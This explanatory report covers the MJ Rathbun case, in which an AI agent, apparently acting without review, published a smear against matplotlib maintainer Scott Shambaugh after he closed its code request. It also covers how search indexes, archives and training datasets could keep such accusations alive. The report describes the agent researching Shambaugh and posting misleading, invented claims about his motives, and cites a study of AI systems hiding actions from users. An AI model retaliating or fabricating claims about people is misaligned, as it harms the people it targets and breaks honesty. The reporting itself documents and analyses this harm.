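# How search engines, archives and AI assistants can prolong accusations written by AI agents

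## The attack on Scott Shambaugh and the fear of a permanent record

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as publishing a web page, with little or no human approval of each step. Such an agent can publish an attack on a person. Search engines may then list the attack, archives may copy it and AI assistants may repeat it. The accusation might therefore become a lasting part of the online record about that person, even if its author has no standing and few careful readers would believe it.

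The worry comes mostly from one case. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain free software in his spare time. The post was a smear, meaning a published attack on a named person's character that is false, misleading or unfounded. Defamation is a narrower, legal term for a false statement of fact about a person that is communicated to others and harms their reputation, though the exact test varies by country. A smear is not always defamation, and the difference matters in this case.

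### A closed code request

Shambaugh's project is matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents and the project's response, a policy that a human must take responsibility for any new code and show that they understand it. At first, the trouble came from people pasting in AI output. Two weeks before the incident, OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, was released along with Moltbook, a social platform for such agents. The project then began to receive contributions that seemed to come from agents working alone.

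MJ Rathbun was one of these. It had an account on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers keep and discuss their code, and it proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three places. By its own measurement, this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the issue was for human contributors. *Incident 1373*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes an excerpt from the news site The Register that dates this to a Tuesday, which would be 10 February.

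About two hours after submitting its code, the agent attacked Shambaugh. It searched his contribution history with GitHub's command-line tool, wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and published it on its own website, dated 11 February. It then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a link blog, reproduced the comment, which ends: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

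The agent also published an account of its own conduct that day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which lists the steps of a "counterattack", including "Made it a permanent public record". One of the lessons at the end is that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior". These phrases are weak evidence of intention, since a language model can produce the vocabulary of a feud without having planned one. The agent's handling of the files bears more directly on permanence. According to the same page, it saved the post in two folders, to suit two different website builders, and uploaded it in two file formats, so the text existed in several files before anyone else had copied it.

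### Insults, guesses and facts

Much of the post is abuse. The agent called Shambaugh prejudiced and a gatekeeper protecting "his little fiefdom". A good deal more is guesswork about his state of mind. The agent wrote that the code had threatened him, made up an inner monologue in which he doubts his own value, and concluded, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." Nobody can check that claim against a record, so Shambaugh can do little more than deny it.

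A smaller part of the attack consists of claims that someone could check. The agent claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request without any technical review because an AI had sent it, and that he had hidden comments by other bots. It also claimed that he had at least seven performance improvements of his own in matplotlib, and as evidence of hypocrisy it compared one of them, a 25% speedup, with its own 36%.

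Shambaugh did close the request because of who had sent it, and he cites the policy as his reason. But the charge is misleading because the agent left out context. In the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and written it up, with the solution and benchmarks, as a practice task for new programmers. This took him longer than making the change would have. If an agent does the task, new programmers can no longer use it to learn. The developers also later decided that the speedup was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so the code would have been rejected on its merits as well. Shambaugh adds that the agent presented "hallucinated details" as truth, meaning details that a model produces without a source.

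In February Shambaugh called the post defamatory, but by March he had backed away from that word. He told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview for a magazine for actuaries, "I don't feel the post was libelous." He said the untrue parts did no material damage to his name, and some of the damaging parts were technically true but would reflect badly on him only if the contributor he had turned away were a person. This is an engineer's opinion and no court has tested it, but it fits the text. Most of the hurtful material is insults and theories about his motives, so a remedy that depends on proving a false statement of fact would cover little of it.

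### The apology and the rebuttal

The agent apologised quickly. Longterm Wiki's list of links on the case includes a post about a "truce" and "lessons" dated 11 February, a day before Shambaugh's first blog post about the attack. The attack and the apology both stayed online at separate addresses, so a reader or a program could find the accusation without the apology.

Shambaugh published his answer on 12 February. In the third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says he spent hours drafting it on the day of the attack because he wanted a strong counter-narrative in place early. He calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target", which seems fair. He had tried coding agents on his own machine and was following OpenClaw's spread, so he knew that the post didn't come from an obsessive, angry human. He had also already had his personal details removed from data brokers'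 sites and frozen his credit reports. His account drew wide attention, with Longterm Wiki listing two threads about the case on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that received about 911 and 2,105 points. Shambaugh judged that the rebuttal had worked "for now", but added that the next thousand people would not be ready.

### The quotations that Shambaugh never wrote

On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica ran an article on the affair that included several quotations Shambaugh had not written and attributed them to his blog. In one, which an AI tool had made up, he appears to warn that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

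Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took responsibility. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports his explanation that he was ill and rushing, and accidentally used a paraphrase of the blog from OpenAI's ChatGPT in place of real quotations. He had first tried Anthropic's Claude, according to Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes*. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI systems from collecting its pages, guessed that the chatbot couldn't open the page and generated something plausible instead. This does not quite match Edwards's account, since a paraphrase suggests that ChatGPT had at least some of the text. Either way, nobody compared the quotations with the blog before publication.

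Ars Technica retracted the article quickly, though reports differ on the timing. 404 Media says that the site pulled it later the same Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later. Ars Technica probably removed the page on Friday and explained why on Sunday, when its *Editor’s Note* (2026) admitted to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The site later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed.

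Even this correction caused some confusion. The only reason given in a separate retraction notice, which the AI Incident Database quotes, was that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and name the actual fault, because readers could take the notice to mean that the whole affair was untrue, as he says some already had.

The made-up quotations in Ars Technica differ from the danger that Shambaugh had described the day before. He feared a relayed accusation, one that an AI system repeats from a page that makes it. In the Ars Technica case, an AI system produced something about a person that no source contained. Had the material been damaging, it would have been an invented accusation, but it was harmless and even flattering. The episode shows that AI-made falsehoods about a named person can get past a professional newsroom that had a written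 policy against this.

### The operator and the question of autonomy

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in the fourth part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it did. The operator instructed the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" once the complaints came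 in.

The statement came with the agent's "soul" document, the plain-English file in which OpenClaw users set out an agent's personality. The file begins by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions include having strong opinions, pushing back against humans or AIs who "bully or intimidate" the agent, and championing free speech. They also include "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh found it remarkable how tame the file was. It contains none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training, and no instruction to harm anyone.

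The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The agent then stopped, whether or not because Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut it down. He had also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account in place as a public record, and the account had gone quiet by the time of his fourth post.

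How far had the agent acted alone? Shambaugh put numbers on it.

| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval | 75% | Research and long posts came too fast for manual work; the prose has the marks of AI text and differs from the operator's; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
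| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could have sent messages throughout; the soul document may be a fake; no logs exist outside GitHub |
| A human wrote the post, or prompted it in a chat session, and posed as an agent | 5% | Nothing like it had happened before; an early study attributed an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity to humans posing as bots |

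Shambaugh's best physical evidence is the account's activity record. Using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him, he charted the account's actions on GitHub and found 59 hours of unbroken activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in. No person stays active that long without a break, so the chart is strong evidence against a human impostor. It is much weaker evidence against an operator who gave one order, because sending a message takes a few seconds. Shambaugh himself told Weiss that someone could have been steering for part of the time. The gap between 75% and 20% therefore rests on less solid evidence: the operator's word, a personality file that the operator supplied, and a judgment about what a troll would have done next.

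Others were less persuaded. Before the operator's statement, 404 Media wrote that the public information couldn't establish whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. Techdirt thought the operator had probably prompted the attack. Even within his 75% estimate, Shambaugh leaves open whether the operator wrote a combative soul document or the agent made it combative by editing it, which agents are invited to do in OpenClaw's default file.

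Whether a program or a person thought of the post makes little difference to what happens to it, because a search engine can list the page either way. It matters more to a target who wants the page removed, because somebody has to answer the request. Shambaugh told Weiss that tracing the operator would require a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and then another to the email provider, with no certainty of getting a name.

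### How rare such cases are

Shambaugh wrote in February that he knew of no earlier incident of the kind. On 14 November, the social scientist J. Nathan Matias (2026) posted a request for cases of AI agents "used for harassment & intimidation". He asked whether anyone was collecting them, and he linked to Shambaugh's story. He said he expected such harassment, intended or not, to become more common. His request suggests that no well-known collection of cases existed by then, though there may have been other cases.

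The one famous case is thinly documented. The AI Incident Database lists six reports on the attack. Four are Shambaugh's own blog posts, one is the article in The Register, and the last is the Ars Technica retraction.

Published cases probably undercount real ones. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that incident databases draw heavily on news reports, which favour novel, emotive and easily told stories. The study instead examined more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that users had shared on the social network X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems had pursued aims at odds with their users' wishes, hidden what they were doing, or shown related behaviour. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period. This is evidence that agents misbehave in ordinary use far more often than the news suggests.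 However, these incidents are not a count of smears, which the method would tend to miss because the people who share transcripts are mostly the system's own users. The target of an attack has no transcript to share and may never learn that the page attacking them exists.

### How a post reaches someone who never looked for it

A post on an obscure website spreads through crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and download what they find. Search companies, archives and AI companies all run them. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away or try to block them, as Shambaugh's blog does with AI systems.

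A search engine draws its results from an index, a database of the pages its crawler has collected. A page that isn't in the index can be online for years without appearing in a search. An archive keeps copies of pages as they were on a certain date, and the original owner doesn't control those copies. When Ars Technica took its article down, Shambaugh could still link to an archived copy.

An AI assistant can get the same post through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the assistant fetches web pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. Training adjusts a model's weights (the very large set of numbers that determine its output) using a huge body of text. After training, the model can answer without looking anything up.

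If the owner deletes a page, an assistant that relies on retrieval can no longer fetch it from that address, though it may find a copy elsewhere. Deletion does not change the weights of a model already trained on the page. Shambaugh's reply could appear in a retrieval-based assistant's answers as soon as the assistant could find and open it, but the weights of a model trained before 12 February cannot reflect it. An assistant that retrieves pages can also show which ones it used. An answer drawn from the weights alone has no such record, so the person it describes may not know which page it came from.

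Shambaugh's blog blocks AI crawlers, which keeps what he writes there, including anything in his own defence, out of AI systems. The agent's website could remain open to the same crawlers.

### The fear in six premises

Shambaugh worried more about AI assistants finding the post than about people finding it. He thought someone who googled his name would be confused, but would then ask him about it or click through to GitHub and understand. But he asked whether, "when HR at my next job asks ChatGPT to review my application", the assistant would "find the post, sympathize with a fellow AI", and report that he was "a prejudiced hypocrite".

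For that scene to take place, and to go on taking place for years, several separate things have to be true.

1. **People and programs can find the post under the target's name.** It has to be in the index, and it has to rank high enough in a name query, a search or question that consists mainly of a person's name. The agent put Shambaugh's full name in both the title and the web address.
2. **The post survives deletion.** Copies have to outlast the source post, the page on which the accusation first appeared.
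3. **Assistants retrieve it.** An assistant has to fetch the page when someone asks about the person, and then use it in the answer. Shambaugh tried several chatbots on his own case, and often their safety filters ended the conversation.
4. **Models learn it.** The page, or some copy of it, has to enter the training data and leave enough of a trace for a model to repeat the accusation later with nothing to look up.
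5. **People believe it and act on it.** An employer who reads the accusation has to let it count against the applicant. By Shambaugh's estimate about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, although commenting on a stranger costs nothing and turning down a candidate does.
6. **No remedy reaches every copy.** Removal from the website, from search results and from AI systems has to leave something behind that still does harm.

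The fear can be justified even if some of the six premises are false. An assistant could repeat the accusation because it retrieved it or because it was trained on it, and either would be enough for Shambaugh's scenario. A human recruiter with a search engine could also do the damage without an assistant. Belief matters more, because an accusation that everyone finds but nobody believes is mostly a nuisance. The record would be permanent only if the second and sixth premises are true. If they are false, a smear may still lose someone a job in the month it appears, which is a serious harm but a different problem from a lasting record.

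Shambaugh's case is an unusual test of the fear that an AI agent's accusations will become a permanent record. Within days his name was attached to a detailed rebuttal, press coverage and an entry in an incident database, so a program that looked him up could find plenty besides the agent's version. The premises behind that fear are more likely to all be true for someone who has little presence online, learns of the accusations late and has no blog with an audience.

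## How a post comes to appear under a person's name in search

Most of the steps that lead a search engine to list a smear are automatic. Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works*, written for website owners, divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving results. A page can drop out at any stage, and even an indexed page may go unseen for years.

### From a new page to a search result

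No central registry of web pages exists, so Google has to find them. Its crawler, Googlebot, discovers pages through links, and site owners can also submit a list of their pages. Googlebot may take a long time to find an attack that nobody links to. The Rathbun post was easier to find because the agent linked to it from a discussion on GitHub. Anyone who linked to it afterwards, even to condemn it, gave crawlers another way to reach it.

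Googlebot doesn't download every page it discovers. Some pages need a login, some are on faulty servers, and some have owners who have told crawlers not to download them. When Googlebot does download a page, it runs the page's code as a browser would, because on many sites the text appears only after the code runs.

At the indexing stage, Google analyses a page's text, title and images and checks whether the page duplicates another. It groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one, which searchers will usually see. If an agent publishes the same text at two addresses, Google will probably group them. An apology is a different text, so Google would not group it with the attack and would have no particular reason to show the two together. Google doesn't promise to index every page it processes, and it may leave a page out because of low quality.

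The last stage begins when somebody types a query. Google finds matching pages in its index and ranks them by relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors that can include the searcher's location, language and device. A target who searches for their own name may therefore see different results from an employer in another country. An indexed page can also fail to appear because it doesn't match what people search for or because Google rates its quality as low. A smear with the target's full name in its title should easily match a search for that name. Low quality could still keep it out of the results, but how much quality counts depends on what other pages the engine can show.

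### Who can keep a page out

Website owners have two main ways to keep a page out of search. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers may not fetch. A "noindex" rule in a page's code marks that page as one search engines should leave out of their index. A crawler has to fetch the page to read its noindex rule, so an owner who also blocks the page in robots.txt may keep the rule from working.

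Google offers these controls to the people who run a site. In a case like Shambaugh's, that means the agent or its operator, so the target can use neither control. One man who ran a site for anonymous accusations charged $699.99 to change the code of the offending posts so that search engines ignored them.

The choice of host may also affect a page's ranking. The agent's site ran on GitHub Pages, a free service that publishes websites from files stored on GitHub, and nobody seems to have measured whether a new page ranks higher for being there. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, scored a site by the number and standing of the sites that linked to it, but it is unclear whether a new site on a well-known host shares the host's score. Researchers treat such sites differently. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give each page the link score of its whole domain in *The uneven rise of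 AI-generated web content*, while He and Govindan (2026) count every full host name as a separate website in *DeGenTWeb*.

The best evidence that the site hosting a post affects its ranking is an anecdote. Hill (2021), a reporter at The New York Times, describes how Guy Babcock, a software engineer in England, searched for his own name in 2018 and found false accusations of paedophilia. Someone had written the accusation across photographs of him and posted them on Pinterest, a large image-sharing site, and they appeared at the very top of his Google results. Hill wrote that Google's algorithms "apparently liked things from Pinterest", but this is a guess from one case, and it concerns images. A post doesn't need a famous host to appear, since many of the other posts about Babcock were on obscure sites and also showed up in his results.

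### Data voids and three people

A weak page does best in search when a query has few other relevant pages, because it can then dominate the results. In *Data Voids* (2018), Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society, call such queries "data voids". They define these as search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". In their example, far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and far more has been written about it. Voids are hard to detect, and most do no harm until something fills them.

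Most people's names are probably voids of this kind. Suppose an agent publishes the same attack on three people, and Google indexes all three posts and shows ten results on the first page.

The first target is a dental technician with a rare name. Six pages mention her: a staff list, a professional profile, two race results, a school newsletter and a local news item. The post attacking her is the seventh. Google may rank it last, but it will still be on the first page, and its title will probably look more interesting than the race results.

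The second target shares his name with hundreds of other people, so the attack competes with pages about all of them and will probably not appear in a search for the name alone. But an employer who has his CV can add a city or a former workplace to the query. This removes most of the namesakes and may leave few other results, as in the technician's case. A common name therefore protects him less against a background check than against a casual search. A hurried reader may also think the accusation is about one of his namesakes.

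The third target is a politician with years of news coverage. Hundreds of pages on well-linked sites compete for the ten places on the first page, so a single post on a new site has little chance. It can still surface if someone searches for her name together with the subject of the accusation. If the attack itself becomes news, the accusation can also reach the first page inside someone else's article, usually with some context. Publicity moved Shambaugh closer to this situation within days.

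### The slander sites

The closest human precedent is a group of websites that published anonymous accusations against private people. The New York Times investigated them in 2021, mainly through the reporters Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik. Hill began with the Babcock family. Posts had accused Babcock's wife, siblings, cousin, aunt and teenage nephew, calling the men child molesters and the women thieves and scammers. The posts were traced to a woman whom the family's estate agency had dismissed in 1993. Her targets included 45 people who sued her for defamation and about a hundred others, many of them connected to her old legal disputes. Software written by Babcock's brother-in-law counted more than 12,000 defamatory posts over two years. She denied writing many of the posts, but a Canadian judge held her responsible in January 2021.

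In Hill's account, the attacks became much less frequent but did not stop while the woman was in prison for contempt of court, possibly because the sites copied posts from one another. Hill also describes a relative of one of the lawyers under attack, who applied for jobs for months in 2019 without an offer. She then applied under her maiden name, which the posts did not mention, and quickly had three interviews and two offers. This is one anonymous person's story, and she might have received offers anyway. But her qualifications had not changed, and the obvious difference was what an employer would find under her name.

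For Krolik's investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, he and Hill downloaded every post from a dozen of the most active sites, more than 150,000 posts about some 47,000 people. They then searched Google and Bing for about 6,000 of those people. For about a third, the posts appeared on the first page of results, and for more than half, the sites appeared at the top of the image results. Google suggested adding "cheater" to the search for roughly 500 of the names. Such a suggestion steers a curious searcher from a name search, where the posts have some competition, to a narrower query, where they have almost none. At the top of one Ohio woman's results, Bing displayed a statement in bold that she "is a liar and a cheater", in the format it uses for facts about presidents.

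The people in the sample had an average of just over three posts each, on sites whose owners wanted them to be found, yet about two thirds had none on the first page of their ordinary search results. A single post on an unknown site should be even less likely to appear there for the average person, though not for someone with a rare name.

Krolik also ran an experiment on himself. He wrote a post calling himself a "loser who will do anything for attention", added an awkward selfie, and put a version on each of five sites. Each selfie had a different hidden watermark so that he could trace copies to their source. The first copy appeared within two hours, and within a month the five posts had led to 21 more on 15 sites. After three months, Bing was suggesting "loser" as an addition to his name, and one of the sites ranked first in Google image results for him. This happened even though his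 name was far from a data void, since he had articles in The New York Times.

The copying had a commercial motive. Advertisements for removal services appeared beside the copies, and removing all the posts would have cost Krolik about $20,000. He and Hill found that the same people often ran the sites and sold the removals. An AI agent's post has no such business behind it, and it would not spread this way unless somebody submitted it to one of these sites. Other kinds of copying don't need a profit motive, but Krolik's 21 copies in a month are a poor guide to their speed.

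### Google's change of June 2021

Before these articles appeared, Google had been ranking such sites lower and, at the end of 2019, had started accepting requests to remove links to sites that charge for taking posts down. Krolik used the request form to ask for the removal of one address, which disappeared from his results three days later. Google then removed the other 25, although images from the sites kept coming back.

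Lowering a post's rank had not worked for people with little else about them online. Google's executives told Hill and Wakabayashi (2021), in *Google seeks to break vicious cycle of online slander*, that they had been unaware of this until the newspaper's reporting. The technician in the example above has the same problem, because a lower rank doesn't move the attack off the first page when there are too few other pages to replace it.

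In June 2021 Google announced a ranking change intended to stop slander sites from appearing in searches for people's names. It also created a category of "known victims". Once someone reports being attacked on a site that charges for removal, Google automatically suppresses similar content in searches for that person's name. This should extend beyond the reported page to copies the victim hasn't found yet.

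Hill and Wakabayashi checked a handful of people whose results had been full of such posts. For some, the posts had gone from the first page, and for others only one remained, from a new site called CheaterArchives.com. In Search Engine Land's *Google demotes libelous content in search through its predatory sites algorithms*, a consultant who had worked in reputation management for years said that older complaint sites such as Ripoff Report had also become less visible. Both observations date from the month of the announcement, and the second comes from someone who works in the reputation trade. Nobody seems to have repeated Krolik's count of 6,000 names since, so it is not known whether the improvement lasted.

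Google finds slander sites partly through victims' complaints, and CheaterArchives.com was too new to have any. It also did not openly offer removal for money, which made it harder to bring under Google's policy. A new personal website run by an AI agent would likewise have no complaints against it and no open offer of paid removal. By Google's 2021 description, the Rathbun post alone could not have made Shambaugh a "known victim", because nobody was charging him to take it down.

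### Machine-written pages in search results

Search engines might also rank an agent's post lower because a machine wrote it, or the post might be hard to find among all the other machine-written text. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much machine-written text is online, and two of them look at how it ranks.

Graphite, a marketing agency whose clients want to appear in search results, gives the highest estimate of how much online writing is AI-generated. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* finds that about half of newly published English-language articles are mostly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on a tenth of English-language pages. Visokay and colleagues, who are academic researchers,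 put the share at almost a quarter of pages in all languages. All three studies took their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular scans of the web. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined ranking on Google, and He and Govindan, at the University of Southern California, examined ranking on Bing.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Result |
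|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, new articles | 55,400 articles published from January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% of articles from early 2026 mostly AI-generated |
| Bestvater and colleagues | About 490,000 English pages, 2021 to 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% of pages in July 2026; over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with a correction for errors | About 24% of pages in August 2026 |
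| Graphite, Google results | First two results pages for 31,493 keywords, June 2025 | Surfer | 14% of articles; 7% of those in first place |
| He and Govindan, Bing results | Sites in the top 20 for 10,000 how-to queries, 2025 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 13.6% of sites mostly machine-written |

Estimates of how much online text is AI-written differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Graphite looked at new articles, while the other two samples include everything still online, much of it older than ChatGPT. This also explains why Graphite finds a plateau while Visokay and colleagues find growth speeding up. If AI keeps writing half of new articles, its share of everything online still rises. It does not explain the gap between the other two estimates. For pages only in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure. They correct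 for text that the detectors miss, and they may count lighter AI editing, but it's hard to say whether this accounts for all of the difference. Many texts also mix human and AI writing, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, and no detector can cleanly separate the two.

Graphite's ranking results look encouraging for someone an AI agent has accused. Machine-written articles made up 14% of the Google results but only 7% of those in first place, and human-written pages tended to rank higher than machine-written ones for the same keyword. The true shares may be lower, because Graphite puts Surfer's false positive rate at 4.2%. If that rate held in this sample, about 10% of the articles and 3% of those in first place would be machine-written.

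A study by He and Govindan found almost no such penalty on Bing. The median rank was 12 for mostly machine-written sites and 11 for the rest, and at least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. The two studies covered different engines and queries, and one classified articles while the other classified whole sites, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Graphite also warns that many hidden factors affect rank. One is how well connected a site is. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least-connected part of the web and on 11.6% in the best-connected part, so a machine-written page may rank low because few other sites link to its site.

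To penalise machine-written text, a search engine would first have to recognise it. He and Govindan built test sites with models released in 2026, and their open-source detector caught none of the sites made with several of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector identified all the new test sites they tried it on, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, against about $300 for the open-source one. Google also doesn't treat machine authorship as a violation in itself. A spokesperson said in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) that not all AI-made content is spam. Google's rule against "scaled content abuse", which it has since updated according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), targets pages designed to manipulate search, and a single angry post about an engineer doesn't fit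 that description well.

None of these studies tested searches for people's names. Graphite chose keywords from subjects such as food, travel and cryptocurrency, and He and Govindan used the titles of wikiHow articles. Thousands of pages compete for queries like those, so even a small penalty can push a page too far down the results for most people to see it. Almost no pages compete for a rare name, even with so many machine-written articles online, because hardly any of them mention the person. For someone like the dental technician, an agent's post needs little more than to be indexed to appear in the results. Apart from Google's judgement of quality, the agent or its operator controls the settings that could keep the post out of the index.

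## Archives, datasets and rewritten copies

When an operator deletes an agent's post, it disappears from only one address. By then, an archive may have captured the page, somebody may have copied the files behind it, a crawler may have added it to a dataset, and other websites may have retold it in their own words. Different people and organizations hold these copies, and most of them have no reason to care what the operator does.

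| Copy | Who holds it | Does a search for the target's name show it? | Who can get it removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact capture of the page | A web archive, such as the Wayback Machine or archive.today | Seldom; readers mostly arrive through a link or the original address | Mainly whoever controlled the original page |
| Technical duplicate, such as a copied repository or an earlier version of a file | GitHub, under the agent's account or someone else's | Possibly, especially once the original has gone | The account's owner; others can report the account to GitHub |
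| Dataset copy | Common Crawl, and everyone who has downloaded its files | No | Nobody, for files already published; site owners can opt out of later crawls |
| Rewritten account | A news outlet, aggregator or content site | Yes, like any other page | The publisher, if someone persuades it |

The copies that are hardest to remove are mostly also the hardest to find by searching for the accused person's name. Rewritten accounts are easy to find, but they usually include some context, such as the fact that a machine wrote the attack. So an accusation can easily outlive its source post without many people seeing what is left of it. However, AI assistants can open archived captures that a name search wouldn't show, and ChatGPT and others have used archived copies of news articles when a paywall blocked the original. Some rewritten accounts also get the story badly wrong.

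### Whether the source post is still online

The Rathbun post stayed up after the agent apologised, which Shambaugh took as a sign that no operator was watching. Sources conflict on whether the post was later removed. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, posted on the community forum of the security company Sysdig around the time the agent shut down, reports that the post "has since been taken down" and links to a copy of the text. Shambaugh's account of the operator's statement, from about the same time, doesn't mention a removal.

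The forum's author may simply have followed a dead link. Rathbun lists a faulty address among the day's "obstacles". The agent's first comment on the closed request linked to the wrong place, so the agent had to delete it and post another. It is uncertain whether the post is online now. If the forum's author was right that it was deleted, the linked copy shows that the text remained on the web.

Taking down the page might not have removed the text from GitHub. Rathbun's profile there lists the website's files as a public repository, so anyone could have "forked" it, or copied it to their own account. It isn't known whether anyone did. Google would probably treat a fork's copy of the post as a duplicate while the original is online, but the copy could replace the original in the results once the original is gone. A repository also normally keeps earlier versions of its files, so the text stays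 in the history if the owner deletes only the current version.

### What web archives will remove

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, runs the Wayback Machine. According to its help page *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, people who want captures of their own site or account excluded should email the URLs, the period they want excluded and the dates when they controlled the site. People with other requests can write to the same email address and explain what they want removed. Staff review each request but don't guarantee that they will grant it. The Archive has a separate page for intimate images published without consent, but the help page lists no separate process for false accusations.

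The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, a form hosted on Jotform, defines control more precisely. The applicant must have registered the site's domain name, held its web hosting account, or held the user account that posted the material. According to a note on the form, the "simple mention of someone's name" is typically not enough.

For the Rathbun post, these rules favour the agent's operator over Shambaugh, the person it accuses. The operator could ask for an exclusion, having controlled the account that published the page. Shambaugh is named in the title but never controlled the page, so he would have to make his case through the general address, with no guarantee of success. Even a successful request may only hide the capture, since the Archive promises to exclude pages from the Wayback Machine but doesn't mention deleting its files.

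A target has fewer clear ways to get a copy removed from archive.today, a separate service with an anonymous operator. Anyone can ask it to save a page, and users can't delete a capture. It ignores robots.txt on the grounds that it acts for a human user. Its keyword search runs on a Google tool, which implies that Google has indexed at least some of its captures. The investigative group Bellingcat notes in a guide for researchers that the service has "no public deletion policy". However, it did remove child sexual abuse material in November 2025 after AdGuard, which runs a filtering service, contacted it.

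IntelTechniques' *Archive Site Removal Guide*, written for people who want more privacy, recommends using archive.today's abuse form and choosing "Copyright" as the type of abuse. In the template letter, the sender first claims to own the domain. If the operator ignores the letter, the guide recommends sending a formal copyright notice. Someone smeared by an AI agent can't honestly send that letter, because somebody else owns the site that published the smear.

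### The altered captures at archive.today

People treat archived web pages as evidence because they assume nobody edits them. In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors found that archive.today's operator had edited archived pages. Mitchsavl (2026) describes the episode in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, published in The Signpost, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors.

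Jani Patokallio, a blogger, had investigated who runs archive.today. In January 2026 the archive's operator added code to its CAPTCHA page that made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to Patokallio's blog in an attempt to overwhelm it. English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to the archive, many of them to sources that survive nowhere else, so editors were reluctant to give it up. On 18 February they found that the operator had also altered some archived pages, replacing the operator's alias, "Nora", with Patokallio's name. Two days later they agreed to stop using the archive, remove the links and eventually block new ones. The closing statement, which longform.social reproduces, lists both the attack on the blog and the alterations as reasons, and describes the alterations as "rendering it unreliable".

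Other projects were slower to act. French Wikipedia followed the English edition, but an administrator declined to block the archive across all Wikimedia sites because one edition's decision wasn't enough to justify it.

Someone who has only an archive.today capture cannot tell whether the operator altered it. Such tampering may be rare. One reader of The Signpost pointed out that the known cases concerned a single, unusual dispute, and nobody has shown that the operator altered many of the about 500 million pages archive.today had saved by 2021. Editors could check this time because a second archive had also saved the page. *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), by the web archiving research group WS-DL, shows that archive.today later changed one capture back to "Nora", while the Japanese archive megalodon.jp had kept the version with Patokallio's name.

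The small edit put a real person's name on a page where it didn't belong. The same edit to a capture of an attack could move the accusation from one person to another. Asking for something to be removed may also expose the person who asks. Editors concluded that "Nora" was probably the name of a real person whose only connection to archive.today was an earlier takedown request. The operator had also made a removal request, asking Patokallio to take down his own article temporarily.

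### Whether Common Crawl can delete a page

Common Crawl's copies of web pages matter because AI companies train models on them. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. An employer is unlikely to look up an applicant in Common Crawl, because its public index is searched by web address rather than by name.

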